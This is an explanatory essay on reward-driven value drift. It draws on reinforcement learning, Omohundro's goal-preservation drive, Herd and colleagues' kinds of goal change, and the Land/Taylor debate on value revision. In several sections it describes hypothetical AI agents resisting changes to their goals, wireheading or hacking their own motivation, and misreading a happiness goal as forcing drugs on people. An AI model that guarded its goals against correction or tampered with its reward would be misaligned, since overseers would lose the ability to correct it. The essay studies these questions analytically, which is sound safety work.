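# Reward-driven value drift in agents that revise their own values

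## How reward can change what an agent pursues

Reward-driven value drift is a change in what an agent pursues that happens because reward strengthened some of its behaviour, not because the agent weighed reasons for the change. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. Such drift matters to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because developers train many AI systems by reward. It also matters because one of the field's older arguments is that a capable agent will protect its goals from change.

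People sometimes change their values by thinking about them (call this reflective revision), and many regard that as a good thing. Someone who accepts reflective revision can't object to reward-driven drift merely because it changes values. Any objection has to concern how the change happens or how it affects the agent's later thinking. So it helps to ask in each case whether the agent's goals changed at all, whether they changed through reasons, and whether the agent kept its ability to think about the change. The first question is harder to answer than it looks, and answering it requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning.

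### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions, without being shown the correct answers. The agent acts, its situation changes, and it receives a number called the reward, which the training process uses to strengthen or weaken whatever produced the action. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for everything else.

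The agent's policy determines which action it takes in each situation, or with what probability. Its value function is a learned estimate of the long-run reward that will follow from a situation or an action. A chess move that gives up a piece earns no immediate reward, but it can have a high value if it usually leads to a win. This forecast of reward is different from the agent's values in the sense of what the agent cares about.

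The agent improves the forecast by a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error

In the simplest case, the prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1, and a rate of 0.1 means that the agent corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error each time. When an action leads to further choices, the agent compares its old estimate with the reward plus the estimated value of the new situation. Value therefore spreads back to earlier situations, so one that reliably comes before reward acquires a high estimate even if it gives no reward itself.

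An agent can use what it has learned in two ways. In model-free choice, it looks up its stored estimate of each action's value and takes the action with the highest one. In model-based choice, it uses a model of the world to predict what each action would lead to, then judges those outcomes. A commuter makes a model-free choice when she turns left because left has always worked, and a model-based choice when she hears that the road is closed and works out another route. Model-free choice takes much less computation, but model-based choice adapts better to new information.

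### Utility is something else again

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent's *effective* utility function is the ranking of outcomes that best fits its actual choices, though some choices may contradict it. An observer can work out this ranking from the agent's behaviour, so it need not exist anywhere inside the agent.

The reward comes from the training process, the value function is the agent's forecast of that reward, and the effective utility function is an observer's summary of the agent's choices. The three often match, but they can differ. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay adapted from a talk at a 2019 summer school on AI, explains the difference by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who were good at replicating, but few humans pursue replication as such, or far more of them would donate sperm and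 eggs.

The essay's other illustration is an imagined agent that learns to solve mazes. It gets reward for reaching the exit door, which happens to be red every time in training. The developers then freeze the policy and put the agent into new mazes with blue doors and some red objects. The agent might still find the door, or it might break down and walk into walls. It might also walk past the door and go competently to a red object in every maze. In that last case, it seems natural to say that the agent's goal is red things, although it only ever got reward for reaching doors.

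In a standard reinforcement learner, the policy picks each action without access to the reward that will follow. The training process then uses the reward to adjust the policy between actions. *Utility ≠ Reward* concludes that the policy can't pursue the reward function itself, and that at best it pursues some internal representation that matches it. A trained agent might still come to represent reward and aim at it, but the fact that reward shaped an agent doesn't prove that the agent aims at reward.

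Researchers can infer an agent's objective from its behaviour or look for it in the agent's internal workings, and the two approaches could give different answers for the same agent. The effective utility function is defined by behaviour. The essay favours looking inside, on the grounds that an account of how a system decides explains more than a generalisation about what it does.

### A preference that reverses

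Suppose a model-free agent with a learning rate of 0.1 repeatedly chooses between two activities. Activity A always gives a reward of 1.0, which the agent already estimates correctly. Activity B always gives a reward of 2, but the agent initially estimates it at 0.2.

If the agent always chose the activity with the higher estimate, it would do A forever and never find out about B. Designers usually prevent this by having the agent choose at random now and then. If it does so on one step in ten, and half of those random choices are B, it will take about 120 steps on average to try B six times.

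On the first try the prediction error is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, so the estimate for B goes up by 0.18, to 0.38. The next four tries bring it to 0.54, 0.69, 0.82 and 0.94, and the sixth brings it to 1.04, above A's 1.0. (After *n* tries the estimate is 2 − 1.8 × 0.9ⁿ.) From then on the agent does B except when it picks A at random, and the estimate for B climbs towards 2.

A ranking inferred from the agent's choices would put A above B at the start and B above A at the end. The agent only did some arithmetic six times, without ever considering the merits of the two activities or whether it would be good to prefer B.

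One interpretation is that the agent's goals did not change. It wanted reward from the beginning and corrected a mistaken idea of how much reward B gave. Similarly, a diner who discovers that the restaurant across the road is better than her usual one still wants a good dinner, but has a better idea of where to get it. The opposite interpretation is that the agent's goal changed from A to B. On this view, reward changed the agent's estimates, but the agent never sought reward itself.

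The definition of the effective utility function doesn't settle which answer is right, because the two answers count different things as outcomes. If the outcomes are amounts of reward, one ranking (more is better) fits the whole history, allowing for the agent's early ignorance, but if the outcomes are doing A and doing B, the ranking reversed.

A further experiment partly answers whether the agent pursues B or reward. Let the estimate for B settle at 2, and then stop rewarding B. A model-based agent that pursues reward goes back to A as soon as it is told of the change. The model-free agent has no way to use that information, so it keeps choosing B. Each unrewarded try lowers its estimate by 10%, and the estimate falls below 1.0 only after seven tries. If the developers had switched learning off beforehand, the agent would have kept choosing B indefinitely without reward. So "it pursues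 B" predicts this agent better over a handful of choices, while "it pursues reward" predicts it better over hundreds of steps with learning switched on. The right answer seems to depend on the agent's internal workings and the time span considered. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner later developed a general account from the idea that reward changes agents and need not be what they aim at. His account bears directly on the case of a drug tried once.

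The question matters for safety because the two answers imply different risks. If the agent pursued reward all along, its goal has not changed, and anyone who knows what is rewarded can roughly predict its behavior. The danger then comes from the reward. Developers may have rewarded the wrong thing, and a capable agent that pursues reward has a motive for wireheading, which means getting the reward by tampering with the signal or with its own motivation instead of doing the work.

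Suppose instead that the agent's goals changed. An inspection that found its goals harmless before those six tries of B would then be weak evidence about its goals afterwards, and any system that goes on learning while in use could drift in the same way. A better reward would not be enough to fix the problem. As *Utility ≠ Reward* points out, even if developers proved that some objective was safe to reward, they would still have to get the agent to adopt that objective rather than another that earns just as much in training. An agent with goals of its own might also see a change to those goals coming and try to stop it.

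### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

The argument that it would try comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", one of which protects their utility functions from modification. By a drive he means a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk about the paper, gives the reasoning more or less as follows:

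1. An intelligent system takes the actions that are most likely to accomplish its goal.
2. Among the things it can do is to alter its own software or hardware, and an alteration of that kind affects everything it does from then on.
3. The system judges the alteration as it judges any other action, by the goal it has now.
4. If the alteration changed the goal, the later system would work for something else, possibly for the opposite. A system that loves books might pick up the goal of burning them, through some mutation or on the suggestion of a malicious arsonist, and it would then do worse than fail at its original goal. It would act against it.
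5. By the present goal such an alteration therefore looks terrible, and the system will avoid it and guard against it.

Omohundro adds that the system will want to spell out its goals, because its later versions will also modify themselves, and they can do so in the service of its present goals only if those goals are explicit. He expects the system to express them as a utility function, because a theorem in economics says that an agent can be exploited unless it acts as if it maximised some expected utility. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This traveller can drive in circles for ever, wasting time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards.

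He allows three exceptions. First, a utility function might refer to itself. For instance, if it places value on the time during which the stored utility function reads zero, the system can best satisfy it by overwriting it. Second, storing the function might take so many resources that the system gains by deleting parts it doesn't expect to use. The third exception, which he finds more interesting, concerns threats. A system might change its utility function to place value on revenge, even when taking revenge harms the system itself, and show this change to its rivals, because a rival who believes the threat will leave the system alone.

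The argument depends mostly on step 3, the claim that the agent judges a change by its current goals rather than the goals it would have afterwards. This is called current-utility evaluation, and not everyone agrees that rationality requires it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent that gives up a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. The online discussion of the paper includes a simplified version of one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows she will stop wanting to unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it. She does everything the painting requires on the first day, then leaves the wall unfinished on the second, when she no longer wants to finish it. According to the argument, she never neglects a goal she has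 at the time.

The critic who retells the story thinks its protagonist does go wrong when she decides against the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it. One of the paper's authors, replying to another commenter, suggests that an agent could look ahead with its present goal in mind and still treat a later failure as irrelevant, since by then it will no longer have that goal.

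This dispute is partly about what to call a goal, but it also involves a real difference, which another participant in the same discussion puts in symbols. Let V₀ be the agent's present ranking, Vₜ its ranking at a later time *t*, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent that maximises the sum of V₀(sₜ) over time has good reason to protect its ranking. One that maximises the sum of Vₜ(sₜ) has no such reason, and would do best to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve. Omohundro's conclusion follows for agents of the first kind. The author who took part in the discussion accepted that AI systems might plausibly turn out like that, but maintained that instrumental rationality by itself doesn't guarantee it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory and finds that instrumental rationality does produce some bias towards keeping one's desires, though not a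 guarantee, even for an agent with randomly chosen desires. Formal work on self-modifying agents specifies exactly what role evaluation by current utility plays.

Very little of this applies, as it stands, to the agent that came to prefer B, because that agent never had the option to accept or refuse a change to its preferences. They changed as a by-product of trying B. For Omohundro's argument to apply, the agent would have to care about A as such, foresee what six tries of B would do to it, and be able to avoid B. Goal preservation gives an agent a reason to refuse changes it foresees, but reinforcement works just as well when the agent doesn't foresee them.

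### Four kinds of goal change

An account of goal change therefore has to cover changes that nobody chose as well as deliberate ones. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), distinguish four kinds:

- Motivation drift, an actual change in what the agent is motivated to do, as when someone learns to like mushrooms.
- Representation drift, where the goal stays the same in name but the agent's understanding of the world changes, and with it what the goal applies to. Someone might decide that cows count as pets and so deserve the protection that pets get.
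- Motivation hacking, where the agent deliberately edits its own motivation system so that its goals become easier to satisfy.
- Representation hacking, where it deliberately alters its picture of the world so that its goals seem satisfied. An agent that values fluffy bunnies might simulate them and save itself the trouble of looking after real ones.

If the agent in the A/B example did change its goals, it underwent motivation drift. Herd and colleagues trace this kind of change in humans to the spread of value by association, in which things that predict reward become rewarding in their own right. This is how people learn to value money and, the authors remark, how they come to collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry.

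Herd and colleagues claim that hard-wiring an agent's goals, the obvious remedy, makes representation drift worse. Designers would fix the goals at the start, forbid anything that merely predicts success from becoming a goal itself, and make the agent reason all the way from each action to the fixed goals every time. But a hard-wired goal uses the concepts that the designers had when they wrote it, and a learning agent keeps revising its concepts. Even an order to maximise diamonds, which can be defined as an arrangement of carbon atoms, may stop working as intended once the agent learns about quarks. A goal of human happiness is much more likely to fail. An agent might begin by making people happy in ordinary ways and conclude, as it learns more, that forcing heroin on them would achieve its goal better.

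Humans seem to suffer less from this, which the paper attributes to the protection of motivation drift. A hard-wired agent would lack that protection. The paper borrows the example of a Christian who helps the poor because God commands it and promises an afterlife, but who then loses the faith. If helping the poor had been only a means to reach the afterlife, it should stop when the belief does. In practice, such people often keep helping and find a new justification in moral philosophy or common decency. On this account, helping the poor had gained value of its own through long association with the religious goal, so it survived the loss of the original reason.

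The authors offer this as a hypothesis, and the example alone isn't enough to support it. Perhaps the believer cared about the poor all along out of sympathy, and the religious reason had little to do with it. If the hypothesis is right, though, the new justification comes after the value it justifies. When asked, the former believer will sincerely endorse their concern for the poor and give reasons for it, but those reasons won't explain how the concern arose. Endorsement after the fact is therefore weak evidence that a value came about through reasons, even when the value is admirable.

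Whether an agent would hack its own motivation depends on what it pursues. Herd and colleagues imagine an implant that would keep a person in ecstasy, without the drawbacks of ordinary drugs and with long enough pauses to look after their physical needs. Someone who decides by their current goals will refuse the implant, because they would stop caring about those goals and leave them unfulfilled, while someone who decides by total future reward will accept it. So an agent that predicts what will happen in the world and judges the prediction by its present goals should, in principle, be safe from hacking itself.

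Herd and colleagues are only partly persuaded that an agent should judge everything this way, in part because it takes so much computation. An agent with limited resources has to choose its thoughts as well as its actions, and it can't work out the full consequences of every line of thought before starting one. Humans seem to limit their thinking by using model-free estimates of what is worth pursuing. Herd and colleagues therefore suggest a hybrid in which the agent selects its thoughts by the model-free method, which takes less computation, and applies the full model-based check to its actions, especially any action on its own motivation system. This would guard against deliberate self-tampering, but reinforcement could still affect what the agent thinks about. The agent could pass the check on every action it considered and still learn, through the same calculation that raised the estimate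 for B, never to begin certain lines of thought.

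## Gandhi and the pill that makes him think better

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates goal preservation with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he knows that he would kill people if he took it, and he doesn't now want anyone killed. He would be happy with his new desires afterwards, but that doesn't affect his decision.

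The philosopher Nick Land thinks this story hinders thought more than it helps, because Gandhi can judge the change before it happens. In a blog post called "Will-to-Think", Land offers Gandhi a different pill that will greatly improve his thinking but may also lead him to revise his values, perhaps radically. Nobody can tell him how they will change, since only someone who has taken the pill can think the revision through.

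Even if Gandhi wants to protect his present values, whether he should take Land's pill depends on how likely it is to make him violent. Suppose he gives his present life a score of 0, a wiser life in the service of peace +10, and a brilliant career of violence −100. If the chance of turning violent is 5%, the pill's expected score is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and he should take it. At 20%, the expected score is −12, and he should refuse.

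Land would object that the scores come from the Gandhi who hasn't taken the pill, and that the better thinker might find some of them mistaken. Much of the disagreement over Land's pill seems to be about how Gandhi regards his values. He has a reason to defer to someone who can guess better if he regards them as his best guess about what is worth doing, but not if he regards them simply as what he wants, however clever his later self may be.

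### Land's will-to-think

Land calls the desire to take the pill the *will-to-think*. It is a drive to keep thinking, including about one's own values, without exempting any of them in advance. He developed the idea on *Xenosystems*, a blog that combined reactionary politics with metaphysics and later became a book. *Book review* (2024), by Jessica Taylor, who posts online as jessicata, explains the idea and partly defends it. Taylor once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety institute associated with Yudkowsky.

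Land asks whether there is anything people trust above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing, and he claims that any answer except "no" defeats itself. Someone who answers "yes" has to work out what deserves the higher trust, and can only do so by thinking. She therefore relies on thought to find any good reasons for putting a value beyond its reach, and if she doesn't look for reasons, she can't justify her choice to anyone who asks. Land adds that nobody can think about whether to obey the will-to-think without having already decided to obey it.

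This argument proves less than Land needs. When Gandhi thinks about the pill and refuses it, he relies on his present judgment, but that doesn't commit him to relying on whatever judgment the pill would give him. A juror can trust careful reasoning and still refuse hypnosis that would sharpen her mind but might also change her verdict. She refuses because she doubts that the resulting verdict would come from reasoning, not because she ranks anything above reasoning. Gandhi can have the same doubt about the pill. Land describes a pill that changes values by improving thinking, but a pill that changes them directly, as a side effect, might feel the same to the person taking it.

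Land also argues from competition. Some people will choose to think without limits and others won't, and he expects the first group to win. In a review, Taylor largely agrees but cautions that keen thinkers may be slow to prepare for a fight, because they want strong evidence before they treat anyone as an enemy. Thinking also takes time and energy, so competition could favour those who think just enough and then act. If the unlimited thinkers did win, that would show that their way of life spreads well, but not that their values are better.

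Both arguments rest on a view about where goals come from. Land holds that every final goal in nature began as a means to something else and then outgrew that purpose. He therefore expects the only real purposes to be the drives that Omohundro described as useful for almost any goal, such as gaining resources and improving oneself, with intelligence as the greatest of them. *Artificial Will*, a philosophical essay, reaches a similar conclusion from Nietzsche's idea of the will to power. It argues that an intelligent system needs means such as cognitive enhancement, creativity and resources whatever it wants, so pursuing means must be a fundamental drive in all such systems and their true end.

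Even if every agent needs these means, it doesn't follow that they are every agent's real end. Everyone who pays rent needs money, but not everyone wants it for its own sake. The inference requires some process that turns means into ends. Herd and colleagues described one when they explained how things that predict reward become rewarding themselves. But that process is reinforcement, which can happen without deliberation. So if Land is right about the history, part of what he credits to intelligence may be reward-driven drift.

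### Taylor on values that people have thought about

Taylor is inclined to take the pill. It seems obvious to her that values a person has thought about are better than values the person hasn't. In the comments on her review, she advises people to think about what is valuable and to trust the values they reach on reflection more than their current ones, rather than fear losing their current values by thinking more. She presents this as an option rather than a duty, though she agrees with Land that those who decline it will be at a disadvantage in the long run.

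Her main reason is that unexamined values don't cover most of what they would need to cover. She asks how a rabbit would like the stars to be arranged if someone could turn the stars into computers. The rabbit has no view because it can't represent the question. Humans are in a similar position towards much of the universe, whose physics they still don't fully know. On her account, people need thinking to form definite wants about most things, as well as to get what they already want. It would therefore be foolish to fix the first, rough version of one's values for ever.

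One commenter objects that some people think hard about morality, conclude that there are no objective values, and decide to keep the ones they have. That seems right, so reflection needn't change anyone's values. Taylor's more modest claim about the pill is that a lot of thinking will change them in practice. She also says she has much more will-to-think than most people. When her friends played a game of guessing each other's highest value, someone guessed "computer science" for her and she didn't object. A person like that will naturally find thought-out values better, which is a reason to be careful with the word "obvious".

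Taylor only partly agrees with Land. In a follow-up essay, *The Obliqueness Thesis*, she places her view between two others. The *orthogonality thesis*, which Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom defend, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. Yudkowsky's strong form says that building an intelligent agent to pursue a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The *diagonality thesis*, Taylor's reconstruction of Land's view, is that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor rejects diagonality and strong orthogonality. She thinks agents have "oblique" parts that change with intelligence without all converging, so they don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed.

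One of her arguments starts from something close to what Herd and colleagues call representation drift, which she doubts can be repaired satisfactorily. In a discussion under the essay, she compares the problem to that of someone who has a floor plan of a house in mind, then learns that the house has more rooms than they thought, connected differently. They can stretch the old plan to fit in many ways, and choosing among them looks more like expressing a preference than discovering a fact.

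Another argument is that an agent's behaviour doesn't determine its beliefs and its values separately. An agent that maximises expected utility scores each action by multiplying the probability of each possible world by the utility of the action's result in that world, then adding up the products. If we double the probability of every rainy world, halve the utility of everything that happens in the rain, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, all the scores change by the same factor, so the agent chooses exactly as before.

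For instance, a man thinks the chance of rain is 20%. To him, carrying an umbrella is worth 6 in the rain and 8 in the dry, and not carrying one is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry. Carrying it has an expected value of 7.6 and going without has 8, so he leaves it at home. His neighbour thinks the chance of rain is one in three, but cares half as much as he does about anything that happens in the rain. For her, the expected values are about 6.3 and 6.7, so she also leaves her umbrella at home, and the two would agree about any other option. If the man came to share his neighbour's beliefs and values, nobody could tell from his choices. When someone's choices change, an observer often can't tell whether their beliefs or their values changed. The agent in the earlier example that came to prefer activity B was ambiguous in much the same way.

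Taylor also uses a formal model of thinking called logical induction. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among computer programs, with a theorem prover settling the bets. The probabilities become more consistent with each other over time, though statements that no proof can settle may end up with different probabilities in different versions of the system. Taylor suggests adding a symbol for utility, so that the system would revise its judgments about which outcomes are good as it reasoned, even without new observations. This is close to a mathematical model of reflective revision in which further thought improves the judgments without determining where they will end up.

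Her remarks about the human brain come closest to discussing reward. She doubts that the brain has a separate store of values that reflection and language do not affect, and she suggests that even a part that looked like one might resemble the value function that a neural network learns in the deep Q-learning algorithm. If human values are anything like that, reward can change them whether or not the person is thinking.

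### From trust in thinking to distrust of reward

Taylor evidently doesn't welcome every change of values. When a reader of *The Obliqueness Thesis* asks about its practical side, she recommends thinking about "how to reduce value drift while accepting intelligence increases on the margin". She doesn't explain in that reply which changes count as drift. The following argument is a reconstruction, which takes her trust in reflection as its starting point and adds some facts about reinforcement:

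1. A reasoner may trust changes in its values that come from thinking, even when it can't foresee them.
2. Thinking earns this trust because it responds to reasons and leaves the reasoner able to find and undo its mistakes.
3. Reward can also change the reasoner's effective utility function, sometimes drastically.
4. Such a change need not come about through reasons, and it can leave the reasoner with a habit of not thinking about the matter.
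5. Trust in thinking therefore gives the reasoner no ground for trusting changes of that kind.

A child whose parents praise her for sharing may become generous without weighing any reasons, and her generosity isn't worse for that. The argument shows only that someone who accepts Land's pill because she trusts thinking hasn't thereby agreed to whatever changes reward makes to her values.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is open to doubt because thinking can go wrong too. People talk themselves into mistaken conclusions, and clever people can do it more convincingly. Taylor herself describes how the search processes inside an AI system might produce a sub-process with its own aims, which then takes over the rest of the system. One of her readers replies that a careful agent could build defences against this, as a body has an immune system. So the premise should claim only that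 thinking tends to expose its own mistakes if it continues for long enough, not that it is reliable in general. Reward by itself has no tendency to expose its own mistakes.

Premise 3 holds for the simple agent that reversed its ranking of two activities after six tries. It is less clear whether anything so drastic happens in more complicated agents, since they usually have several motives at once. In *peligrietzer's Shortform*, the online writer peligrietzer gives the example of taking ketamine before studying mathematics. The experience directly reinforced doing it again, but it also taught the writer what doing it again would lead to. An established motive was strongly against that, which left the writer disposed not to do it again. Because reinforcement usually works gradually, an agent often has time to notice where an activity is leading before it comes to prefer it. This makes drastic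 drift less likely only if the agent does notice.

Premise 4 makes noticing uncertain. Dropping an unpleasant line of thought brings relief, and that relief can reinforce dropping it, much as it does for someone who avoids thinking about an unpaid bill. In the discussion of Conjecture's *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, one participant describes people who become wealthy and keep accumulating wealth, apparently because that is less uncomfortable than returning to the question of what they ought to value. Such people may never have decided that wealth matters most, and might well decide against it if they thought about it.

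Land has a particular reason to accept this part of the argument. He insists that the will-to-think is a desire and can't exist unless it makes itself wanted, and reward strengthens and weakens desires. A person could agree with Land on every philosophical point and still gradually lose the inclination to think because of pleasant distractions. Taylor gives a mild example in her review, where she admits that she enjoys thinking but often finds herself absorbed in thoughtless pursuits.

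### Unendorsed change, whatever its cause

Someone attached to goal preservation may see no need to distinguish value changes caused by thinking from those caused by reward. Gandhi rejects the murder pill because it would lead him to kill, and he would have the same reason to avoid a book that would persuade him to kill. On this view, a change is bad if the agent doesn't endorse it, however it comes about.

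The view is consistent, but it leaves little room for reflective revision. A person can't endorse the results of her thinking in advance, because if she already knew them she wouldn't need to think. But she can endorse the process, by deciding to hold whatever values she would reach by considering the evidence carefully and listening to objections. She can then approve of one process and not another, so the cause of a change matters again. Someone who insists on endorsing the results must turn down Land's pill and, strictly speaking, any long stretch of thinking that might change what she cares about. The reconstructed argument has nothing to add for such a person, because it is addressed to people who already accept premise 1.

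As the objection shows, reward isn't always suspect. A man who wants to enjoy playing the piano might give himself a piece of chocolate after each practice session, hoping that the pleasure will spread to the playing. If it works, reward has changed what he likes. But he had reasons for starting, he knew what he was doing, and he can stop if the results disappoint him. His own thinking about the method gives him good reason to trust the change. Changes that nobody chose and nobody is checking remain worrying.

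### Values that began as reinforcement

A harder objection is that human values came from reinforcement too. Children learn to care about fairness, honesty and other people partly through approval and disapproval. They learn to reason this way too, because a good argument brings praise and solving a problem feels pleasant. If reward shaped both the values and the reasoning meant to examine them, it seems arbitrary to trust the reasoning and distrust the reward.

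*Artificial Will* compares Bostrom's school with its "neorationalist" rivals, such as the philosopher Reza Negarestani. Negarestani believes that a true intelligence must be able to reshape its own goals without end, while Bostrom believes that an AI system could pursue almost any goal its designers gave it. According to the paper, both schools hold that one can't derive what ought to be from what is, and so can't reduce reasons to natural causes. If the distinction between thinking and reward depended on that doctrine, anyone who regards the mind as a physical system might want to give up the distinction.

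A change in values can have physical causes and still respond to reasons. Calculators respond to sums in a similar sense. Physical causes fully explain what a working calculator and a broken one display, but only the working one changes to the right answer when someone types in a different sum. We can therefore ask of any value, wherever it came from, whether it would change if the person learned something that counted against it. The model-free agent's preference for B failed this test when the reward stopped. A person who came to value honesty through her parents' approval can ask what honesty is good for, notice cases in which it does harm, and adjust.

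The objection does show that the difference is one of degree. Few changes in a person come purely from reasons or purely from reinforcement. In the ketamine example, a single experience provided both reinforcement and information, and the two had opposite effects. A scientist may change her mind because of the evidence and also because her colleagues approve more of the new opinion, and she probably can't tell how much each contributed. A weaker version of the argument still holds, in which a change deserves this kind of trust to the extent that it responded to reasons and is still open to them. This version is harder to apply than the original because the person who changed has to judge that extent.

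### Safer ways to think better

Land presents Gandhi's choice as all or nothing, and the commenter who raised the point about people keeping their values also rejects that framing. Gandhi could look for other ways to become more intelligent and pick the one least likely to upset his values. He could first study the nature of morality to clarify what "preserving" or "subverting" a value means. Or he could study which methods of thinking tend to lead to correct philosophical conclusions before applying them to himself. Taylor replies that the pill is not very realistic, and that the lesson about thinking in general is what matters.

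The commenter seems right about Gandhi's options, which fit the reconstructed argument well. If thinking deserves trust because it responds to reasons and can correct itself, then Gandhi should want to become more intelligent in a way that preserves both features. He might take a small dose, wait a month, write down what he has come to believe and why, and show it to friends who haven't taken any. If they can follow his reasons, that is some evidence that reasons caused the change. If he can only tell them that they would understand if they took it too, they should worry. The same precautions would make sense for someone whose values might be drifting because of reward.

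These precautions have limits. Studying morality before taking the pill may itself change Gandhi's values, so he can't make himself completely safe in advance. Friends who think less well than he would on the pill may fail to follow a good argument. If he takes small doses, each new Gandhi might approve of the next dose, even if the last one held values that would have appalled the first. Land could also answer that while Gandhi is being careful, less careful people are already taking the full dose. That may be a reason for him to hurry, but it gives him no assurance about what the pill will do to him.

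### When tests of endorsement disagree

If we ask the agent whether it endorses the change, it may answer differently before the change, after it, and after further thought, so its endorsement may not settle such cases.

Suppose a history teacher, Ines, starts posting videos in January to get people interested in the past. Every evening she checks the number of views, and a high number pleases her. Over the year, the numbers strengthen some of her habits and weaken others. By December her videos are much shorter, she often mocks other historians, and she has stopped reading messages that correct her mistakes because they spoiled her evenings. Someone asks her about each of these changes twice, in January as a hypothetical and in December after they have happened. Then she takes a month off to think about what she wants from the videos.

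| Change | In January | In December | After a month of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter videos | Against | In favour | In favour |
| Mocking other historians | Against | In favour | Against |
| Not reading corrections | Against | "I don't do that" | She doesn't think of it |

In January, Ines judged by her old values, but she also had little experience. She opposed short videos because she assumed they must be shallow, and she learned otherwise by making them. If she had allowed only changes she endorsed beforehand, she would have prevented one that she now has good reasons to be glad of.

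In December she has the experience, but the changes have affected her judgment. She approves of the mockery because it brings views, which she has come to care about. An agent that has drifted will often approve of the drift for this reason, as Gandhi would have approved of the killing after taking Yudkowsky's pill. This doesn't always happen, since plenty of smokers want cigarettes and wish they didn't. But an agent's approval of a change in its values after the change has happened isn't good evidence that the change was an improvement.

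Her month of thinking does better on both counts. After considering what each does for her viewers, she keeps the shorter videos and gives up the mockery. But she doesn't go back to reading corrections. Nobody has argued her out of reading them, and she would probably start again if the question came up, but her habit of not reading them keeps her from examining that habit. A friend who asked whether people ever pointed out mistakes might help her more than another month alone.

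Even when nothing blocks reflection, its result may depend on when it begins. Imagine that the January Ines and the December Ines could each think for as long as they liked. If diagonality were true, and longer thinking made them more intelligent in the relevant sense, their final goals would converge, and drift would be a temporary problem for anyone who kept thinking. If values were wholly independent of intelligence, thinking wouldn't bring their goals any closer, and a year of rewards could make a permanent difference. Taylor's view implies something in between. Thinking would correct some of what the rewards had done, but the two might still end up with different values, each stable on reflection, and then "what Ines would endorse on reflection" would have two answers. None of the three views gives much reason to worry less about the unread corrections, since even if diagonality were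 true, that change could be undone only if Ines went on to think about it.

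## The person who stops thinking about an unpaid bill

Ines, the history teacher, stopped reading corrections because they spoiled her evenings, and a month of honest thought didn't lead her back to them. She could avoid them by leaving messages unread, but people can also learn to avoid a subject when nothing in front of them reminds them of it. Starting to think about a subject is a choice too, and if discomfort follows, reinforcement makes that choice rarer, as it would any other action.

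Owen gets a bill from his dentist that is higher than he expected, and he puts it in a drawer. The next morning he remembers it while making coffee. His stomach tightens, he turns on the radio, and the feeling passes. After a few mornings like this, he no longer thinks of the bill when he makes coffee. He never decided to ignore it, and if someone asked him whether people should pay their dentists, he would say yes.

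The online writer Roko Mijic described this pattern in 2010 and called the avoided subject an "ugh field". He suggested that the brain may learn by something like the rule that spreads value, good or bad, from an outcome back to the situations before it. At first only the consequences hurt, such as a fine for paying late. Then the sight of an envelope hurts, because envelopes came before fines, and eventually even the thought of the post does. By then Owen feels the discomfort before he has begun to consider what to do, so he never reaches a decision. He has acquired a thought-suppressing heuristic, a learned habit of avoiding or dropping a line of thought.

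### Why Owen doesn't simply believe that he has paid

If discomfort can train thoughts, it is puzzling that it doesn't also train beliefs. Owen would feel much better if he believed he had paid the dentist.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes online, takes up this puzzle in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Someone who visits lion country and gets mauled should become less inclined to plan such trips, so reinforcement improves the parts of the brain that produce plans. But recognising a lion is also unpleasant. If reward trained the visual cortex, the cortex would learn not to recognise lions, and the next lion would eat the person. Alexander infers that some brain regions are "behavioral" and learn from reward, while others are "epistemic" and don't.

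Some activities fall between acting and perceiving. If you glimpse a large yellowish shape at the edge of your vision, you have to turn your head to find out whether it's a lion, and reward can affect whether you turn it, because turning your head is an action. Alexander thinks most people would turn their heads, yet many people who suspect they are behind on their taxes don't open the program that would tell them. He guesses that the brain handles a task as new as taxes partly with circuits that reward can train. If reward could train all of the processing, people could teach themselves that their taxes were done, and no letter would convince them otherwise. If it could train only 5% of the processing, that might be enough to teach them not to check.

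The 5% is an illustration, and Alexander offers his guess about taxes and brain circuits as speculation. He uses the same model to explain *motivated reasoning*, the tendency to believe what is comfortable, and he finds that explanation "obvious, almost tautological". A politician whose program failed has to choose which reports to read and how closely to read them, and each choice is a little like turning one's head. The politician also has to decide how far a contrary fact should change his mind, and Alexander suspects that reward may affect that step too. He considers the possibility that some of this processing evolved to be sensitive to reward because that kept people happy and on good terms with their group.

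The AI researcher Steven Byrnes gives a similar account in *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), but his doesn't require the brain to assign taxes to the wrong circuits. He argues that prediction errors train a person's beliefs. People don't keep opening their wallets expecting to find them full of cash, because each look corrects the belief. Reward trains what people do and attend to, which determines what evidence they see. So Owen can't make himself believe that he has paid, but he can avoid reminders that he hasn't.

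Byrnes's version seems preferable because it assumes less and fits people like Owen. They usually have a vague belief about the bill that they don't examine, and rarely a false one.

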